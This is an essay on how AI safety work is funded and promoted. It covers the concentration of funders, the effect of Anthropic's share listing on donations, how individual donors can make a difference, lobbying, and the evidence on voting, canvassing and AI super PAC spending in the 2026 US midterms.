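A newer version of the charge concerns money flowing back into the field. Effective altruists joined Anthropic, the company became very valuable, and its staff can now fund the groups that train safety workers and scrutinise AI companies. If most donors work for one company, a fellowship whose graduates test that company's models may find money more easily than one whose graduates campaign to shut it down, even without anyone ordering it. Drug companies create a similar problem when they pay for doctors' training, even if every lecturer is honest.

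The reply to this worry is that Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with one another, and governments and older foundations also pay for AI safety work. One critic has proposed a test. If the worry is justified, Anthropic wealth will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety non-profits within five years, and groups that call for binding limits on AI will grow more slowly than the rest. The results would be better evidence than anyone's assurances, although slow growth could have other causes.

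### How the community comes to agree

Recruiters also pass on beliefs. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. The paper examines four places where the field's ideas form and spread: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. These reinforce one another. For example, a student might follow careers advice to a forum, read there that AGI is five years away, decide that research is urgent, and write a paper that other forum members cite. The paper opens with a similar imaginary student, who ends up building language models at a technology company and reading about safety in the evenings.

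*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that members of the AI safety community may all make the same mistake, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has its own jargon, and has a large influence on policy for its size. It proposes that researchers publish enough of their evidence and methods for outsiders to challenge them.

A study of how beliefs spread in the field can't settle whether they are true, since medicine also has jargon, mentors and reputations. But it does affect how much weight to give agreement, because agreement among twenty people who read the same forum and took the same course is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty who formed their views independently.

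Alignment researchers also don't always know what their colleagues think. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), they mostly rejected the idea that safety research and making AI more capable are incompatible, but expected their colleagues to accept it. A newcomer could easily adopt a view because it seems to be the consensus, even though most researchers don't hold it.

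### Whether to recruit more widely

Recruiting people from other backgrounds is an obvious way to address shared blind spots. *Thoughts On Expanding the AI Safety Community* argues for recruiting economists, political scientists, writers and artists. An economist who designs auctions, for example, knows how to write rules that still work when everyone is trying to get around them, which is useful for regulating companies that are racing to develop AI.

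The same essay lists reasons for caution. Established professionals may not be interested, and a larger community is harder to coordinate and has more disagreements. One reader worried that a broader focus would distract from preventing extinction. Another described some hostility between people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as discrimination. However, disagreement also helps a community find its mistakes.

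The dispute is sharpest over organisers from the environmental and labour movements, whom one of Zurek's critics thinks the field has overlooked. Transformer argues that the field issued its warnings before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. Labour and environmental organisers build such coalitions for a living.

In the late 1980s, AIDS activists, many with no scientific training, learned enough about drug trials to argue with the researchers running them, and within a few years some sat on the committees that planned the trials. Their example supports the safety leaders who think a capable outsider can pick up the necessary context quickly.

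Outside organisers' skill with volunteers would be useful in a local group, but not for choosing which of 2,000 applicants will make a good researcher. They would also bring their own priorities, and a union organiser might reasonably care more about layoffs than about extinction. A field-building group could find out how serious a problem these differing priorities are by hiring two or three organisers for a year, which would cost less than one round of most fellowships.

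## Do small donations still matter when a few funders give hundreds of millions?

A trial of that kind needs someone to pay for it, and most AI safety money comes from very few sources. Manifund, a website where donors can pay for projects directly, keeps a digest of the field's funders. In November 2026 it gave these figures for the eight largest:

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
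|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion, not all for AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |

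Five smaller funders bring the totals to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied 72% of the 2025 total.

The 2026 total is too high because the $1 billion is Coefficient Giving's budget for catastrophic risks of every kind. Its public database listed about $287 million in the relevant programmes for 2026 when Manifund checked. The database omits some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Adding those two brings the figure above $500 million, already more than in 2025.

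Several other figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors, gave its $200 million target in hiring materials that it has since taken down.

Some of the money is also counted twice. Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million to BlueDot, which now makes its own grants. Moskovitz put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round alongside its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, and both men back Lightcone Commons. Manifund doesn't think the double-counting changes the overall picture much. But three of the eight funders depend partly on Moskovitz, so the field has fewer independent sources of money than the table suggests.

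If 10,000 people each gave $5,000, they would raise $50 million, less than 3% of the 2026 total. Being a small share of the total doesn't make a gift less useful, just as a meal feeds someone whether or not a large charity is feeding a million others. Large funders matter to a small donor because they affect what the next $5,000 can buy.

### The Anthropic money

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could lead to donations far larger than all these sums. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a stake worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is almost 200 times what the funders in Manifund's digest gave in 2025.

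The pledge isn't binding. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company's filing leaves the timing and recipients uncertain. A founder could also give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the founders vote their controlling share.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes two other pools of money. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. About half its staff take part in a donation programme, in which the company adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer one. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add roughly $53 billion, at $95 a share. These values can change quickly. The shares fell from $97.17 at the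 end of their first day to $87.64 two trading days later, about 5.6% above the $83 offer price.

Most of this money can't move yet. Many employees must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell or give away most of their shares, which means until about mid-May 2027. The co-founders may have to wait a year. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on. But some staff have had cash for longer. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in an offer that opened in February.

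Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic says much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, will continue inside the company (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). It has suggested that the Public Benefit Fund might address AI's effects on jobs. Its other recent commitments include $200 million for work on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

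Charities working on other causes also hope for a share. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to expand, and that a group that funds research on wild animals has talked to Anthropic employees. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones but thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

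Even a small share of the $76 billion from employees and the company's match would change the field. If 5% went to AI safety over five years, that would be $760 million a year, more than all the funders in the digest gave in 2025.

Groups that accept that money would also find it harder to look independent of Anthropic. Critics were already questioning such groups' independence before the listing. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that organisations warning about the dangers of AI had backing from the company's allies. Groups that criticise Anthropic, such as the Center for AI Safety, may get none of this money.

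Some funders have tried to protect their independence. In October, Coefficient Giving said that by default it would donate any shares it acquires in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Moskovitz and Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their own stake into a non-profit in 2025. These steps remove a financial motive for treating a company leniently, but many donors who made their money there will still sincerely sympathize with its approach.

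### Following $5,000 to two recipients

Suppose a research charity needs $2 million for next year, and a large funder plans to cover whatever other donors don't. If a small donor gives $5,000, the funder gives $1,995,000 instead of $2 million, and the charity's budget stays the same. Economists call this crowding out.

The gift still frees $5,000 for the funder to spend on something else, so the donor has in effect paid for the last project on the funder's list. If that project is nearly as good as the charity, little is lost. But the funder may leave the money in the bank, especially if it has too few grantmakers to investigate another project, and then the gift may achieve nothing for years.

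The campaign group has no such backer, because the large funder either can't legally support it or considers it too political. The group's budget therefore rises by the full $5,000.

To compare the two, suppose that each $1,000 the charity spends does 10 units of good, and that the same amount would do 6 units in the funder's next-best project. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance the funder would have filled the charity's gap.

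| Recipient | What the large funder does | Expected good from $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Research charity | Spends what it saves on its next-best project | 32 units |
| Research charity | Leaves what it saves in the bank | 5 units |
| Campaign group as good as the charity | Gives the group nothing either way | 50 units |
| Campaign group half as good | Gives the group nothing either way | 25 units |

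In the first row, each $1,000 does 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 units of good. The campaign group is the better choice only if it does more good than that per $1,000. A donor can't assume it will, because the funder may have turned the group down for a good reason.

A small donation sometimes attracts more money from large funders, who get nervous about providing nearly all of an organisation's budget and may give more if it has other supporters. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, once told 80,000 Hours that this effect was real, but that each dollar donated drew in less than one additional dollar. He added that his organisation sometimes supplied 95% of a group's budget anyway.

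Some evidence suggests that the large funders leave good projects for others. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation spends on AI safety. According to Benjamin Todd, by January 2025 the foundation had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems can be sentient, and organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

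That gap has probably narrowed. Moskovitz now also gives through Lightcone Commons, whose project evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A donor relying on a 2025 list of neglected groups should check who funds them now.

### Lobbying groups

People most often recommend that individual donors fund lobbying. American tax law lets a 501(c)(3) charity lobby only within limits and forbids it to support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction. Most donor-advised funds can't give to such groups, and private foundations face extra rules when they do. Neither restriction applies to someone giving from an ordinary bank account. By one campaigner's count, the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) working on AI safety spent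 $310,000.

The missing deduction costs less than many donors expect. From 2026, donors who itemise can deduct gifts to charity only above 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. For someone with an income of $200,000 and a top federal tax rate of 24%, that threshold is $1,000. If they give $5,000 to a charity, they can deduct $4,000 and save $960 in tax, so the gift costs them $4,040. For the same cost, they could give $4,040 to a lobbying group, which would have to do about 24% more good per dollar to be the better choice.

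For someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million, the deduction is worth $341,250, and the lobbying group would have to do about 52% more good per dollar to match a charity. State taxes can raise these figures. People who take the standard deduction lose little or nothing by choosing the lobbying group. Donors whose shares have risen a lot in value save more by giving them to a charity, because they also avoid capital gains tax. Anthropic employees have such shares, which is one reason to expect their money to go mostly to 501(c)(3) charities.

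The case against giving to this niche is that it's better funded than it was. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that lobbies for AI safeguards. That is about 130 times the $310,000 that looked so small the year before. Anthropic describes the gift as a way to make AI policy a more prominent issue, and the measures it supports include tighter export controls on advanced chips. That money will do little for a donor who wants an international halt to superintelligence. But Tallinn has made efforts to restrict AI one of his priorities at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

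Small donors can't always fill the niche either. In 2026, one donor found that ControlAI, which has briefed more than 250 lawmakers on the risk of extinction, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Lobbying also happens mostly in private, so a donor can seldom tell which groups are good at it. A group's tax category is only a rough guide to whether it needs money. PauseAI's American branch is a 501(c)(3) charity that campaigns in public, and one of its supporters says that it and similar charities are short of funds too. For a $5,000 donor, a small campaign group that publishes what it does is probably a better choice than the best-known lobbying organisation.

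### Groups that refuse company money

Organisations that test AI models or criticise the companies behind them have good reason not to take those companies' money. METR, for example, could hardly remain credible as an assessor of OpenAI's models if it accepted grants from the OpenAI Foundation. Small donors can help such groups in a way that large ones can't, because people with ordinary jobs are unlikely to be suspected of giving to protect their shares in AI companies.

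Small donations can be useful even when they only crowd out a large funder's money, because they make the recipient less dependent on that funder. Suppose a watchdog spends $2 million a year and gets 80% of it from one foundation. To cut that share to half without spending more, it needs another $600,000 from other people, or 120 new donors giving $5,000 each. The watchdog does no more work, but it can more safely do things the foundation dislikes.

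Each donor contributes less than a hundredth of that change, and the watchdog has to find and thank all 120. A single institution whose money doesn't come from AI companies can do the same job with less fundraising work. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and it pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It aims to direct about $100 million in 2026, but it concentrates on Europe and Asia, so an American watchdog may still need its 120 donors.

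### Very early projects

Large funders can miss a project because it is too small or too new to reach them. A small donor may know that a former colleague explains technical subjects very well, and could pay for three months of their work before any institution has heard of them. If the project works, a large funder can take over the funding.

There is some evidence of unmet need. A new initiative called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in July 2026, in grants averaging about $30,000. It received 581 applications and funded 33. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Some may have found money elsewhere since.

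But small institutional grants have become much easier to get. By 1 November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. More than 90% were small grants of the kind it decides on within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 people who can each approve quick grants from their own budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Together they have about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Someone with a good idea that needs $5,000 should probably ask BlueDot before asking a friend.

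Individual donors also tend to know less than professional grantmakers, except about people they have worked with. Even professionals miss things. In October, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing it, because it had learned of the recipient's public statements and found them disturbing. A donor evaluating projects alone in their spare time will make more mistakes than a fund with twelve evaluators, and may find it awkward to stop funding a friend whose project isn't working.

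Small donors have this advantage only when they know something specific that institutions don't. Someone who has spent 20 years in the labour movement can probably spot a good union organiser better than any AI safety grantmaker, but just reading a lot about AI probably gives a donor no such advantage.

### Giving before the new money arrives

*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), an essay by a donor who usually gives away half his income, argues for giving early. He imagines that other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 and could give it all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by about 9%, but next year's by only 1%.

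If each doubling of the charity's annual budget does the same amount of good, the second $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as it would next year. The charity may also need time to hire and train people before it can use $10 million well, and the early money would help it get ready.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. One thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares, which is no longer a worry. Another expected many employees to become less generous as they got richer. A third pointed out that the largest funders could also see the new money coming. If they had already moved their own spending forward, a dollar donated in 2025 would have achieved little more than one donated in 2026.

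The figures since then mostly support the essay. Manifund's totals suggest that the field's funding rose a lot between 2025 and 2026, even allowing for the part of Coefficient Giving's budget that goes to other fields. A gift made in December 2025 was therefore a larger share of the field's funding than the same gift would be today. Donors may have a similar chance to give before funding grows again, when employees can sell their shares next spring, but the advantage is probably smaller now that the large funders are spending faster.

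The argument also depends on the recipient. One reader noted that Anthropic's wealth was unlikely to help PauseAI but might well fund research on how models work internally. A tenfold increase in funding is no reason to give early to a group that will never receive the new money, though the group might still need money soon for other reasons, such as a vote in Congress next month.

Early gifts can do damage if they encourage a group to grow in expectation of money that never comes. That happened in 2022 with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest backers. People had left jobs to start AI safety projects with his money, and when FTX collapsed, many more of them were competing for the remaining grants. Anthropic is a different kind of company, but its pledges can be revoked and its shares are volatile. A charity that uses an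 early gift to hire one recruiter takes much less risk than one that signs a lease for 80 desks.

### Directly, through a fund or through a regrantor

Many of the field's best-known funders don't want $5,000. The amounts they ask for are:

| Route | Minimum |
|---|---|
| A project or regrantor on Manifund | None stated |
| Transformative AI Fund | None stated |
| Lightcone Commons | Some chance of giving at least $50,000 in the next round |
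| Longview's private funds | More than $100,000 |
| Partnership with Coefficient Giving | More than $250,000 a year |
| Longview's advice | At least $1 million a year |

Giving directly to an organisation involves no fees and lets donors use what they know, but they have to find out for themselves whether the organisation needs the money. It helps to ask the staff what they would have done without the last $5,000 they received, and whether a large funder would have replaced it.

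A fund pools many people's money and pays someone to choose the grants. For years, the usual choice for small donors was the Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 and gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. It gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its departing managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. These categories include some of the early and political projects that small donors might most want a fund to find.

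The Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, with one full-time employee and about $0.9 million from the old fund. By 1 November it had not published any grants, though it promised a first report before the end of the year. Donors can't yet judge its record, so it makes sense to wait for that report unless they already trust the person running the fund.

A regrantor decides alone how to spend other people's donations. On Manifund, donors can choose a regrantor whose judgement they like, and anyone can see where the money goes. Grants can go out within days. By 1 November 2026, the site had moved about $7 million to about 167 projects that year. Regranting suits donors who have a view about which risks matter but no time to investigate projects. But a regrantor's blind spots and friendships affect every grant they make, although a public record makes these easier to notice.

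Small donors can meet the minimums by holding a lottery. If 20 people each put in $5,000, one of them wins the right to direct all $100,000. Each still directs $5,000 on average, but only the winner has to do any research, and a week of research is much more worthwhile for a $100,000 decision than for a $5,000 one. The winner could also approach Longview or Lightcone Commons. Most entrants' money will go to something another person chose, so they need to trust the other 19.

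### Donating from an ordinary salary or changing jobs

Someone who earns $70,000 a year and donates a tenth of it gives $7,000. That would cover 5.6% of a generalist's $125,000 salary, so it would take 18 such donors to fund the position.

If the employer has a good runner-up, someone who takes the job adds only the difference between the two candidates, not a whole post. Someone 20% better than the runner-up adds the equivalent of a fifth of a post, more than three times what the donation buys. If they are only 5% better, the donation adds slightly more.

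Applicants also have to get the job. For someone with a 30% chance of success who would be 20% better than the runner-up, applying is worth 6% of a post in expectation, before counting the months spent on applications. That is about the same as donating. But a donation also buys less than the full 5.6% of a post if a large funder would otherwise have topped up the charity.

Whether someone does more good by working in the field or by donating depends partly on how hard the job is to fill and how much they can give. If an organisation has spent a year failing to find a chief operating officer, an experienced candidate who accepts the job adds most of a post's worth of work, and no realistic donation from her old salary would match that. A recent graduate competing with 600 others for a programme job may do as much good by working elsewhere and donating. The same may be true of a surgeon who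 earns $400,000 and gives away a quarter of it, because her donations pay for 80% of a post every year.

If Anthropic's employees start giving hundreds of millions of dollars a year to safety research, another $7,000 for research will matter less, and the growing organisations will have a greater need for experienced people to run them. But a campaign group that those employees avoid funding will still need the $7,000.

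## What can citizens do without changing jobs?

Many people who can't spare $7,000 do have a free evening to write to a representative or knock on doors. These activities take so little time that they can be worthwhile even if they achieve far less than a career would. They affect AI policy mainly by changing who holds office or what politicians think their voters want.

### Voting and campaigning

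One vote is very unlikely to decide a presidential election, but the odds are much better in a small local vote. Suppose 3,000 people vote on whether their town should allow a data centre, and support could be anywhere between 40% and 60%. If the roughly 600 possible vote counts in that range are equally likely, one voter has about a 1-in-600 chance of deciding the result. The effect on AI would be small, though, because the company might build in the next county.

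Volunteers can add more votes than their own. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that a visit from a canvasser raised turnout by about nine percentage points among the people reached. Most later experiments have found smaller effects. If a visit raises turnout by four points, a volunteer who talks to 100 supporters adds about four votes.

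Changing people's minds is harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Campaigns did better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Someone who wants to help a candidate with good AI policies will therefore probably have more effect by volunteering before the primary.

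### Contacting representatives

A politician who has heard from nobody about an AI bill has little reason to spend time on it. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points.

That is a large effect for a few phone calls, but few people object to a bill against bullying. Members of Congress also get far more messages than state legislators do, and AI companies employ lobbyists to argue the other side. A state bill is probably the better target for someone with time to write only one letter.

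The best-known AI example of citizens contacting legislators comes from July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Campaigners had asked people to call their senators. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups also opposed the ban, so nobody can tell how much the calls affected the vote.

### What campaign groups ask of volunteers

ControlAI, which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, asks supporters to email their representatives using a form on its website. Its staff also brief politicians in person. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

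This is one of the clearest documented results of any AI campaign, though paid staff contributed more to it than volunteers did. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, and signing commits them to very little. A better measure would be how many signatories later tabled an amendment or voted against their own party.

PauseAI volunteers run local groups, hand out leaflets, meet politicians and hold lawful protests. In June 2025 they demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August PauseAI published an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, that accused the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Stop AI goes further by blocking the entrances of AI companies, and some of its members have been arrested for doing so.

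Most evidence that protests work comes from causes other than AI safety. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Andreas Madestam and colleagues, 2013) examines the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. It compares places where rain kept people at home with places where it didn't, since the rain had nothing to do with local politics. Where the weather was good, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought in more than one Republican vote.

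AI protesters can't count on the same effect, because the Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people to protests in one day and a major party was ready to take up its demands. But the study suggests that a first protest matters largely because some attendees keep organising afterwards.

### Talking to other people

Most people can talk to a colleague about AI risk. Broockman and Kalla showed in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) that a ten-minute doorstep conversation in Miami could reduce prejudice for at least three months. The canvassers asked people about their own experiences and listened to the answers. Similar conversations might work for AI risk, although learning about an unfamiliar risk is different from overcoming a prejudice.

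People can also publish useful resources. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* describes a volunteer who couldn't find a guide to AI campaign spending written for ordinary voters and made one.

Some critics object that talking about extinction draws attention away from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All then said how much various risks worried them.

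Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. They were more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

The experiments are good evidence that one worry doesn't simply push out another. But they measured opinions shortly after people read some headlines, so critics can still argue that discussing extinction crowds out other subjects where time is limited. A Senate committee that spends its only AI hearing of the month on superintelligence can't use it to examine biased hiring software. Volunteers needn't worry much about distracting their neighbours from other AI problems, but they might ask a legislator for measures that help with both, such as a duty to report AI failures.

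### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Rival groups had spent heavily to influence what the winners would do about AI. Most of this money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with the candidates they support.

The two largest networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has backed it substantially but stipulated that the company's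 own gifts can't pay for election spending. Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent against candidates they considered too close to the industry.

Groups that favoured regulation did much better in November. These are the general-election results that Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists:

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
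| Public First, backing Democrats | Four of four candidates won |
| Public First, backing Republicans | One of five candidates won |
| Tomorrow Together | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five targets lost |

These counts depend on definitions. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one competitive race for Leading the Future, the South Carolina Senate seat. But the group also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who won in Florida's 25th district, where Public First supported the Republican. The last two groups' eleven targets include only ten people, because both opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted.

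Estimates of total spending vary for similar reasons. Gage counts $72.3 million spent up to 6 November by super PACs focused on AI. Groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and their opponents spent $27.9 million. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using a different tracker, run by the writer Molly White. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million, but that includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $50.7 million, but that covers only what Leading the Future and Public First spent in the primaries.

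Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five towns there that approved outright bans.

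These local votes had direct consequences, but they were about electricity bills, water and noise rather than AI risk. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 40% of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home and 29% supported one. Yet by about two to one, they preferred letting companies continue to develop advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, rather than pausing development.

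### Why the results don't prove that campaigning worked

Supporters of regulation can point to a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that larger shares named corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. When pollsters asked for the single most important issue, very few voters chose AI. Fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres in a New York Times/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and a Republican pollster told Newsweek that AI came last in his own survey, at 1%.

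These polls are compatible because a voter can call eight things a major factor but name only one as the most important. Most voters probably cared somewhat about AI, and very few chose a candidate because of it.

A small group of voters who feel strongly enough about AI can still matter in a close race. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politicians win by assembling minorities who care intensely about an issue, and Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which have never been top issues for most voters. This is plausible, but showing that it happened in 2026 would require data on how those voters behaved in particular districts.

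The national swing is a bigger problem for anyone claiming credit, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates in both parties for the same reason, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered far more than its support. Nine of the ten people Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance targeted were Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the swing can't explain his defeat. But his is only one race, and he may have lost for other reasons.

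Big spenders with other interests did badly too. Gioino (2026), in *"This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics"*, reports that the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost and that two billionaires lost their own races. Voters may have disliked rich donors in general, or just Republicans.

Groups can also easily inflate their win rates by backing candidates who are very likely to win. According to White, the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Sledge found in late October that AI groups, too, had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

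Some of the advertising had little to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advert praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters could not tell from either description what the candidate would do about AI.

A fairer test would compare districts where the groups spent money with similar districts where they didn't, because a list of winners and losers can't show how much the spending changed the vote. If Republicans lost nine points in the first set and eight in the second, the spending might have been worth about one point.

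The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for Congress in New York's 12th district. According to Stan, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him. Bores came second. But in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, an AI safety advocate said Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, so the attacks may have made him better known. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little on policy from Bores's defeat.

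Public concern probably affected politicians more than it affected election results. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran adverts against technology companies or data centres. One advert in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of extinction. Campaigns pay for such adverts because they expect voters to respond. Hashim now expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring tests of the most powerful models. If it does, the people who spent years raising the subject will deserve some credit, even if they didn't change the result in any seat.

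### Giving hard money

Hard money is a donation made directly to a candidate's campaign. In 2026 a person could give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Only citizens and permanent residents may donate, and they get no tax deduction.

Contribution limits make small donors unusually important. A billionaire can give a super PAC $25 million but can't give a candidate's campaign more than $7,000, the same amount as 14 people giving $500 each. A thousand such people could give the campaign $500,000, far more than any one supporter legally could.

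Hard money is also more useful to campaigns than super PAC spending. A campaign can spend it on staff, offices and rallies, while a super PAC mostly buys adverts without consulting the campaign. Broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, but super PACs often pay much more for the same slot. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* quotes a strategist who says that an outside group's mistakes can damage the candidate it wants to help. Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires because Public First supported him.

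By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000. Bores received $186,000 of this, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI law, received more than $110,000. Wiener won his seat in Congress in November. Bores's $186,000 was less than 1% of what the two networks spent on his race, although his campaign could use it far more flexibly.

None of this shows that the donations changed a result. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, and found that spending made very little difference to the vote. Money probably matters most early in a primary, when a little-known candidate can't yet pay for staff. A donor might also consider state legislators. Their campaigns are usually cheaper, so $500 goes further, and states have passed most of the important American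 AI laws so far.

Donations can also help people meet senior officials. In an experiment with 191 congressional offices, Kalla and Broockman had an advocacy group ask for meetings. When the group described the constituents who would attend as donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part. Large donations also become public, with the donor's name and employer, so they can later count against someone applying for a political job.

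### How political action can backfire

Political campaigns can turn a shared worry into a partisan one. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes how one party's actions on AI can determine the other's position, regardless of what either believed before. So far, opposition to data centres crosses party lines. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Newsweek that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that voted for restrictions. But in the CNBC poll, 80% of Democrats opposed a data centre nearby, twice the share among MAGA supporters.

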